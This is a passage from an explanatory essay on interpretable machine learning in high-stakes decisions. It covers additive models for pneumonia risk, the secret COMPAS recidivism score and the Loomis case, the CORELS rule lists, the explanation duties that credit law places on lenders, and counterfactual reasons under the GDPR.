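After fitting the single curves, the algorithm ranks the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features (46 × 45 / 2) by how well each accounts for the remaining errors, and keeps the highest-ranked. The researchers tested different numbers of pairs on withheld parts of the training data and settled on ten. One of these pairs is age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. A coloured grid with age on one side and cancer on the other can show this pattern, which two separate curves could not represent.

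An expert who distrusts the asthma term can easily edit the model by setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk score. The algorithm shifts every term to average zero across the training patients, so removing one does not change their average risk score.

The graphs also helped the researchers find problems in the data. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led them to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The hospital database had stored a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or missing.

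### Results of the re-analysis

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the 14,199 pneumonia patients and on a much larger task, predicting whether patients leaving hospital would be readmitted within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
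| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and about as well as boosted trees on readmission. Its lead on pneumonia was small, with an AUC about 0.014 higher than that of logistic regression. Much of this lead comes from how the models treated measurements such as age. The logistic regression used age bands that medical experts drew up in the 1990s, and when the researchers gave the additive model the same kind of bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

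The comparison does not include a neural network, a significant omission because the model passed over was one. Caruana and colleagues mention that the old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients. That would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the additive model, and Caruana later described the two as equally accurate. If so, choosing the readable additive model would have sacrificed almost no accuracy, but the team did not have this method in the 1990s. A later section covers how additive models perform on many other datasets.

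Using these figures to choose a model for admissions has another problem. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model gains AUC by rating asthmatics as low risk. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC slightly while making the model safer.

### What the curves can and cannot show

The pneumonia model has 56 terms: 46 single features and ten pairs. A doctor could look through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but could hardly keep them all in mind while assessing a patient. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. This may explain a single prediction fairly well, but it would not reliably reveal a fault like the asthma rule, since someone would have to come across the right term.

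Correlated features are a more basic difficulty. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, consider the extreme case of two features that always have the same value, x. For any curve h,

f₁(x) + f₂(x) = [f₁(x) + h(x)] + [f₂(x) − h(x)]

Two versions of the model may make identical predictions but have completely different graphs. If two features match exactly, one version could show the first as dangerous and the second as harmless, while another shows the reverse. Real features rarely match exactly, but some are closely related. Urea and creatinine, for instance, both tend to rise when the kidneys are failing, so the data may not determine how much of the risk belongs on each graph.

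Zhang and colleagues also tested a less extreme case, using artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three features. When they replaced one of the three with a feature that had helped to generate it, the typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. Someone who saw only the second model would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the replacement feature directly affected the outcome.

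If the model has attributed part of the benefit of intensive care to wheezing or chronic lung disease, flattening the asthma curve will not remove that part. An expert editing the model would need to check the related curves as well.

The choice of fitting method affects the graphs too. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records, where boosted trees and splines had almost the same AUC (0.853 and 0.852). They then kept the patients' real features but replaced the deaths with artificial outcomes generated from known curves, and checked how closely each method recovered those curves. They repeated this test with five sets of curves, scoring the methods each time from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The lowest score was 40 for boosted trees and about 4 for splines, so a high AUC is weak evidence that a model's graphs are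 correct.

Smooth curves can also hide the kind of pattern that made the asthma rule dangerous. In a dataset of intensive care patients, Chang and colleagues found that the boosted-tree curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors probably begin stronger treatment at these levels, so patients just above them do better than patients just below. Splines smoothed the dips away, although their AUC was only 0.006 lower.

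Boosted trees make the opposite mistake. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the boosted trees still drew an abrupt jump at 225. This casts some doubt on the jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, but say they can't rule out an artefact. The graphs show exactly how the model calculates its predictions, but they are a much less reliable guide to what makes pneumonia dangerous.

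### Is tested accuracy enough?

One objection from medical ethics is that doctors have never insisted on this kind of understanding. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. On this view, a model deserves trust if careful testing shows it is accurate, and choosing a less accurate one because it is readable exposes patients to avoidable errors.

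In their 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point drop in admissions among emergency patients with pneumonia would save American hospitals about $89 million a year, in 1994 dollars. They concluded that finding the most accurate model possible was important.

Supporters of this view reply that the data could show who was likely to die under normal hospital care, and that asthmatics did have a lower risk under that care. The mistake would have been to use the prediction to decide who should receive the care at all. Caruana largely agrees, and points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want a model that included the asthma pattern. The two sides disagree about how to prevent the mistake. Supporters would test each model for the specific decision it will inform, while the other side would make sure that people can see what the model has learned.

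The asthma case shows how demanding such a test would have to be. Researchers gave people aspirin to establish that it works, whereas the team tested the network on the records of patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen. A larger test set from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that asthmatics seldom died.

Even the dataset that included patients treated at home did not fully solve this problem. At one cutoff, the network in the 2005 study would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and only five of those 394 had a dire outcome. But 132 of them had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues had to assume that these patients would have done equally well at home, an assumption that fails for asthmatics.

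A direct test would assign patients at random to hospital or home. Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical in 1997 because some severely ill people would have to stay at home. They suggested giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such trials are feasible. The 2005 study cites one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which using a different prediction model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

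A trial of that size could still miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose doctors used the network for 870 patients, of whom 35 had asthma, and it raised the asthmatics' risk of death from 5% to 20%. About five more people would die. If around 95 of the 870 were expected to die anyway, five extra deaths would be well within the range of chance, and better decisions about other patients could cancel them out. The researchers would probably notice the problem only if they thought to look at asthmatics separately. The readable rule gave them a reason to do so before the model affected any patients.

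Readability was not enough, however. The doctors questioned the rule because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, and they might have missed a false pattern that fitted their expectations. An expert who edits a curve can also replace a real effect with a mistaken theory, as the history of mastectomy suggests. The hospital records do not show how many points asthma should add, because they contain no asthmatics who stayed at home. The corrected figure would therefore be a medical judgement, and the edited model would need a trial as much as the network did.

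## Reoffending risk: a secret score against a three-rule list

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It is opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret, whereas the pneumonia network was opaque because of its scale. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. By 2018 officials had used it on more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

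A full COMPAS assessment has 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and staff take the other answers from criminal records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives examples of the questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software converts the answers into separate scores, from 1 to 10, for the risk of any new offence and of a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012.

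Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives only an outline of the formula, which is reproduced in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). The violence score is a weighted sum of five items. Two are the defendant's age and age at first arrest, and higher values of either lower the score. The others are subscales for history of violence, work and education, and past noncompliance. The guide does not give the weights or explain how the answers combine into each subscale. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if those details were filled in. The obstacle is secrecy in Burrell's sense, and disclosure would largely remove it.

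Even the number of inputs is disputed. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that most of the 137 questions assess needs, such as treatment, and that the risk model "has six inputs only". Rudin, Wang and Coker count 26 questionnaire items behind each risk score, plus the two ages. These figures are probably compatible if equivant is counting subscales rather than the answers that go into them.

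### The Loomis case

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation. His two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

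Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using the score violated his right to due process because its secrecy kept him from checking its accuracy, because it relied on group data rather than on him as an individual, and because it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and left the sentence in place. The original judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

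On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, including 12 previous arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that the scores were mistaken. But neither he nor the judge could find out how much any answer counted. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the law professor Brandon Garrett, who finds this ironic because the court relied on judges' freedom to discount a score that they understand no better than the defence does. For example, a judge who doesn't know how many points age or past arrests contributed can hardly tell how far to adjust the risk for a defendant who has just joined a drug treatment programme.

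Because COMPAS's scoring method was secret, the court could not establish how it took a defendant's sex into account. Loomis claimed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that it scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of sex without resolving the dispute, on the grounds that it made the predictions more accurate.

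The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and warn the judge that

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors;
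- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

None of this helps a judge work out whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

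### COMPAS against lay people and two features

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They used records of 7,214 Broward County defendants from 2013 and 2014, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained and published. They drew 1,000 defendants at random, divided them into 20 groups of 50, and had 20 people recruited online judge each group. For each defendant, participants read a short description that included age, sex, current charge and previous offences, predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years, and then learned whether they were right.

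Participants were right 62.1% of the time on average, with a median of 64.0%. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Always predicting "no arrest" would have been right for 55% of the full dataset.

Dressel and Farid also trained two logistic regressions. One used the seven facts that participants had seen and was 66.6% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* The other used only age and number of previous convictions, and performed almost identically to COMPAS.

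In its response, equivant suspected that the researchers had tested the two-feature model on its own training data. This probably wouldn't matter much, because the model has only three adjustable numbers, far too few to overfit data on thousands of defendants. A better objection is that the small model, unlike COMPAS, was trained on Broward County's records. Wang and Han, who compared several kinds of model for predicting reoffending, recommend training them separately for each location, so some of the small model's success may come from its local training data.

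Matching COMPAS's accuracy also does not show how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up, because COMPAS may not be the most accurate model available. Experts designed it by hand, without a standard learning algorithm.

### The three-rule list

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues compared an interpretable model with black-box models trained on the same records. Their program, CORELS, learned this list from the Broward data:

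1. If the defendant is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rule lists like this one were as accurate as random forests on these data. Rudin reports that this list produces false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS does.

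The published list depends on sex, although Rudin describes it at one point as using only age and past crimes and elsewhere calls gender optional. For 19-year-olds with no record, it predicts that a man will be arrested and a woman will not. Some people will find that unacceptable, and they can point to the exact rule they object to, which Loomis could not do.

The list has other weaknesses. It gives only a yes or no, so it treats someone with four prior offences like someone with forty. Another of Rudin's examples, a scoring system learned by a different algorithm, avoids this by adding up points from five yes-or-no questions. A 22-year-old with two previous arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets 2 points, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. The age bands in the CORELS list may not be very stable either, since the version in the 2020 reply to critics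 uses 19 to 20 and 21 to 22. In that reply, Rudin, Wang and Coker say they are not recommending the list for use, but offer it as an example of a model that people can criticise because they can see what it computes.

### How CORELS proves that no better list exists

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The penalty λ keeps the list short. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

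Trying every list would take too long. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 970,200 ordered lists of three and about 6 × 10¹⁹ of ten. CORELS therefore uses branch and bound, which builds lists from the first rule downwards and abandons unpromising beginnings. It can do this because the first rules settle the prediction for everyone they apply to, so later rules cannot correct any mistakes about those people.

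Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, λ is 0.01, and the best list so far has three rules and makes 330 mistakes. Its value is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. The program next tests a pair of opening rules that already misclassify 345 people. Every list that starts with this pair has a value of at least 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365, which is worse than 0.36, so the program can discard all of these lists without examining them.

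Two other kinds of bound shorten the search further. A rule that affects fewer than ten of the 1,000 defendants cannot prevent enough mistakes to offset its penalty of 0.01, so the program rejects any list that contains one. The program also compares beginnings of lists that cover the same people, such as the same two rules in reverse order. Any rules added later will work equally well after either beginning, so the program keeps only the one with fewer mistakes.

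The search ends when the program has extended or discarded every possible beginning. The best list found by then must be the best possible, because the bounds have ruled out all the others. CORELS usually finds this list within seconds and completes the proof that it is the best within about ten minutes. Rudin reports that the Broward data took less than a minute in total.

As the CORELS website explains, the guarantee covers only the training data and the conditions that the user supplied. If the user supplies an age band of 21 to 23 but not 21 to 22, the program cannot choose the second, even if it would work better. The proof also does not guarantee accuracy on new defendants.

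### Why secret scores still sell

Rudin argues that secret scores survive for commercial reasons. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if courts could use three published rules instead. The company also suffers little when a score is wrong, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of the mistake.

It is reasonable to let companies protect their work, since COMPAS took years of research that Northpointe might not have paid for if competitors could copy the result. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept this but argue that the incentive is unnecessary here, because academics already build equally accurate models and give them away. Northpointe also says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring process, but defendants do not. Secrecy prevents less cheating here than it does with spam filters, because defendants cannot change their age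 or arrest record, although they could lie about their friends' drug use.

Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. By 2020, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would still let it charge for the model's use.

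### Typing errors

Long questionnaires give staff more opportunities to enter something incorrectly. Suppose that each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

Rudin uses this kind of calculation to argue that more than half of COMPAS questionnaires would contain an error. But after Northpointe objected, Rudin, Wang and Coker acknowledged that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the questions. The chance of at least one error is about 23% for 26 entries and about 3% for the three inputs of the CORELS list.

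Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A clerk who opens the wrong person's file will get many answers wrong, so errors may fall in fewer questionnaires than the formula implies. Some errors will also leave the final score unchanged.

Typing errors can happen even with short, public formulas. In California, someone entered far too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander. But a public formula lets people recalculate a suspicious score. In the Broward data, Rudin, Wang and Coker found a defendant with 22 arrests and the lowest possible violence score. They could not tell whether the cause was a typing error, the formula or a fault in their own data.

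### ProPublica's analysis of race

Secrecy also makes it easy for outsiders to explain a model incorrectly. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression that predicted which defendants COMPAS would rate as medium or high risk. Its inputs were race, sex, prior offences, the current charge, whether the person later reoffended, and age in three bands. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score.

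Rudin argues that ProPublica's regression does not show that COMPAS uses race. The regression was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, and a surrogate can predict a score well while calculating it quite differently. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the regression's race term could have been correcting for the wrong age curve.

Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to recover the real age curve from the lowest scores that people of each age had received. By their estimate, being 18 rather than 24 adds about 0.9 points to the raw violence score, but ProPublica put everyone under 25 in the same band. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average than the white ones, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race. After subtracting their age curve, the researchers found that race barely helped predict what remained. For one of the two scores,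 adding race reduced the typical error of boosted trees only from 0.521 to 0.506.

This reconstruction is also an outside explanation. The researchers first concluded that criminal history had little effect on the scores. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship. The researchers could find the flaw in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code. Nobody outside Northpointe can check either analysis against the COMPAS formula.

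ProPublica's best-known finding comes from comparing COMPAS scores with later arrests, so it does not depend on the regression or on what the formula contains. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. A score that leaves out race can still produce such gaps, for example through questions about how hard it is to find a well-paid job.

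Defenders of COMPAS instead compare how often defendants it rated medium or high risk reoffended. The figures were 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the rating meant roughly the same for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) likewise finds that each score corresponds to similar reoffending rates for black and white defendants. Both sides' figures can be right because 51% of black defendants reoffended overall, compared with 39% of white defendants. When overall rates differ this much, an imperfect score that means the same for both groups will generally have different error rates for each. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

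### How predictable is reoffending?

All of these models predict poorly. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the one with the higher COMPAS score reoffended sooner about 66% of the time. Northpointe's study reported 68%, just below the 70% that the company cites as satisfactory. Megan Stevenson, who studies risk assessment, told The Verge that Dressel and Farid's results made her think "the ceiling in predictive power is lower than I had thought".

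If the available facts reveal little about who will be arrested, a simple model and a complex one will both soon be as accurate as the data allow. Their equal accuracy is then weak evidence that simple models can match complex ones on tasks with more to learn, such as recognising images. Arrest is also a flawed measure of behaviour, since some people commit crimes without being caught and police arrest others who are innocent. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, criticise researchers' use of this kind of data as a standard test for new algorithms.

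Later studies support parts of the original result. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and found 64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for its own logistic regression. But in three other datasets, people did worse than the algorithms. One reason for the difference was that the original experiment told participants after every case whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out. For violent reoffending, which occurred in only 11% of cases, participants without this feedback were 60% accurate because they greatly overestimated the risk. COMPAS was 89% accurate, although predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been equally accurate.

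Lin and colleagues also tested whether adding ten facts about matters such as employment and drug use improved predictions in two of the datasets. In one of these, their logistic regression placed 80% of the reoffenders in the riskier half of the group, while participants placed 58% there, barely better than chance. Two features are therefore not always enough, but logistic regression, which made good use of the extra facts, is usually considered interpretable. Wang and Han likewise found that interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black-box models and the scores already in use.

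American courts still use these scores, and *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes judges and parole boards as increasingly reliant on them over the past decade. Critics who argue that courts should not hear expert testimony based on such scores cite Dressel and Farid's study as evidence that experts add nothing to common sense. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) replies that common sense is often wrong here, because people tend to assume that someone who has recently been violent will be violent again, when most such people will not be.

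## Credit scoring: when the law requires reasons

In 2016 Burrell noted that credit scorers had avoided machine learning, partly because American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed his answers, but American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, and the European Union now has comparable rules. Such rules force a lender to give up accuracy only if it cannot give an acceptable reason for its most accurate model's decisions, so their effect on accuracy depends largely on which reasons count as acceptable.

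### Reasons for refusal in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. A lender that refuses must state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain why a factor matters. If it refuses a car loan because of the car's age, it must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car's age has to do with repayment.

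Take an invented scorecard:

score = 100 + 5 × (years of credit history) − 20 × (missed payments) − 2 × (debt in thousands of dollars)

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 80. An applicant with four years of history, one missed payment and $15,000 of debt scores 100 + 20 − 20 − 30 = 70, so the lender refuses the application.

One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average eight years of credit history, half a missed payment and $25,000 of debt.

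| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | +20 | +40 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| Debt | −30 | −50 | +20 |

The lender would give a short credit history and a missed payment as its reasons. It would not mention debt, because this applicant owes less than most people who passed.

The calculation is easy because the scorecard gives each factor its own points. In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment may depend on everything else in the file, so the lender first needs a method for dividing the score among the factors. A later section covers these methods and their reliability.

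### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, took the position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A legal commentary on JD Supra points out that buying the model from another company does not excuse a lender either.

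The circular did not ban black-box models. In a footnote, the CFPB acknowledged that some lenders rely on post hoc explanations, but warned that these only approximate the model. Lenders would have to check that these explanations were accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the sample forms on which lenders tick a reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they had bought, ticking "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

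The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) (2025) says they were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, and advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB reasoned that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and brought back only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

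Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. But they no longer have an official statement of how that duty applies to machine learning. The CFPB is now less likely to challenge a lender that takes its reasons from an unchecked approximation, but a refused applicant can still argue in court that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

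### The 2018 challenge on home-equity loans

FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, organised the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. It released anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record had 23 features from the applicant's credit report, such as the number of months since the last missed payment and the share of available credit in use. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, which about half of them did.

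Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin describe the contest in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). By their account, the organisers wanted entrants to build a complicated black box and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University found within a week or two that it didn't need a black box. The difference in accuracy between deep neural networks and interpretable models was less than 1%, within the margin of error from random sampling. The team submitted an interpretable model, although it expected to lose the prize as a result.

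The Duke model has two layers. The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and use of available credit. Within each group, a small logistic regression converts the features into a risk between 0 and 1. A final logistic regression then combines the ten results:

overall risk = σ(β₀ + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₀r₁₀)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the group risks, the weights w set how much each group counts, and σ converts the score into a probability. If an applicant's late-payment risk is 0.8 and that group's weight is 2, late payments add 1.6 to the score. A loan officer can see which group added most to the score and which features in that group were responsible. The model's structure resembles a tiny neural network with ten hidden nodes, but unlike the nodes in Burrell's digit reader, each node uses only related features and has a name that people chose in advance.

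The team also constrained the model so that worse values on certain features, such as more missed payments, could never lower the predicted risk. Rudin counts such constraints as a light form of interpretability because they rule out some absurd results even in a model nobody can fully follow.

An interactive website let people change an applicant's details and see how the risk changed. It also summarized the ratings in short rules, such as that everyone in the data with a certain combination of features was rated high risk. The program accepted a rule only if no record contradicted it. A local surrogate lacks this safeguard and may give one applicant a reason that does not hold for another with the same features.

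Three researchers from IBM won first prize with a method that learns a short set of if-then rules. FICO announced that they had scored highest in a test that measured how long the explanations took to read and how useful they were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction. The Duke team received a separate FICO Recognition Award for its transparent model and its website. Because the test involved experts, the result is little evidence of whether a homeowner who was refused credit would have understood either entry.

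Before the announcement, the audience had to choose who would perform a cancer operation, either a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing the patient or a robot that could explain nothing but failed only 2% of the time. All but one person voted for the robot. Rudin and Radin object that the choice presupposed the trade-off it was meant to illustrate, because nobody offered the audience a robot that was both accurate and understandable.

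The challenge is good evidence that an interpretable model can match a black box on this kind of data, although the account comes from a member of a competing team. With 2,000 test applicants and an accuracy of a little over 70%, chance alone would typically shift the measured accuracy by about one percentage point, so a real difference of half a point could go unnoticed. At a bank that decides 100,000 applications, that difference would mean 500 more mistakes.

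The data also suited simple models, because people had already condensed each credit report into 23 meaningful numbers. A lender working from thousands of bank transactions might find a larger accuracy gap between simple and complex models. One of the 23 features was also a risk score that combined other indicators. Anyone can see how much that score counts in the Duke model, but not how the score was calculated, so secrecy keeps part of the model a black box.

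### Counterfactual reasons

A counterfactual reason is a statement of what would have had to be different for the lender to accept the applicant. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people such statements because lenders can produce them without explaining the model's internal logic. A program searches for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision, and reports that change.

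The refused applicant in the earlier example was 10 points short. Any one of these changes would have been enough:

- $5,000 less debt, which adds 10 points;
- two more years of credit history, which also adds 10;
- no missed payment, which adds 20.

"With $5,000 less debt, you would have been accepted" is short, useful and exactly faithful to the model, which does accept the application once the debt is $10,000. This partly answers Rudin's objection that a separate explanation must sometimes misrepresent the model, since otherwise it could replace the model. A counterfactual can be faithful without replacing the model because it describes the model's decisions on only two inputs, the real application and the altered one. The lender can check both.

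But under the American method, the main reasons for refusing the same applicant were a short credit history and a missed payment, and debt counted in their favour compared with people who just passed. Both accounts are correct, because the American method compares the applicant with successful applicants while the other compares them with an altered version of themselves. A refusal can therefore have more than one correct explanation even when the formula is fully readable.

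The lender must therefore choose which counterfactual to report, and which change is "smallest" depends on how the lender compares dollars with years. An applicant may be able to pay off $5,000 within months but cannot undo a missed payment. A lender that wants to help will report changes that applicants can make, but one that wants to avoid questions can report whichever true statement is least embarrassing.

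Suppose the applicant owes only $10,000 but lives in a district for which the lender deducts 10 points. The score is again 70, and $5,000 less debt would again have led to an acceptance. But an otherwise identical applicant across the district boundary scores 80 and gets the loan. The statement about debt does not reveal the deduction. To detect it, someone would have to vary the address as well, or compare the results of many applicants.

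Counterfactuals can also be fragile. On the scorecard, cutting the debt by more than $5,000 also always leads to acceptance. A neural network without constraints might accept the applicant at $10,000 of debt and refuse them again at $9,000. The counterfactual would still be true, but an applicant who paid off a little more than it suggested would be refused. Constraints like those in the Duke model prevent this if nothing else in the file changes, but something often does. For example, the applicant may close an old account while paying off the debt. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time they reapply.

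A lender also cannot give out unlimited counterfactuals while keeping its formula secret. The first two in the list show that $5,000 of debt counts as much as two years of history. With enough such statements, a competitor could work out every weight in this scorecard.

### The refused phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means for credit scores.

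A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known in the case as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

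In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision. A second court then appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The second court asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the agency to disclose.

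The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. This right exists because people cannot properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A company must explain its calculation, however complex it is. If the agency's real assessment differed from the score it had sent CK, it would have to explain the difference.

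Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The ruling thus makes the company responsible for addressing technical illiteracy. Publishing the invented scorecard might be acceptable, since most people could follow it with a little help, but sending someone 1,850 network weights would not be. The Court of Justice suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual reason, which states how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

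Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally denied access to personal data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected any such general rule, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case. A company that relies on secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. This resembles Pasquale's proposal for a trusted auditor.

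The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same court had held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An agency therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain just because another company sends the refusal. But if a bank employee really weighs the score against other evidence, the right may not apply.

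### The AI Act's right to an explanation

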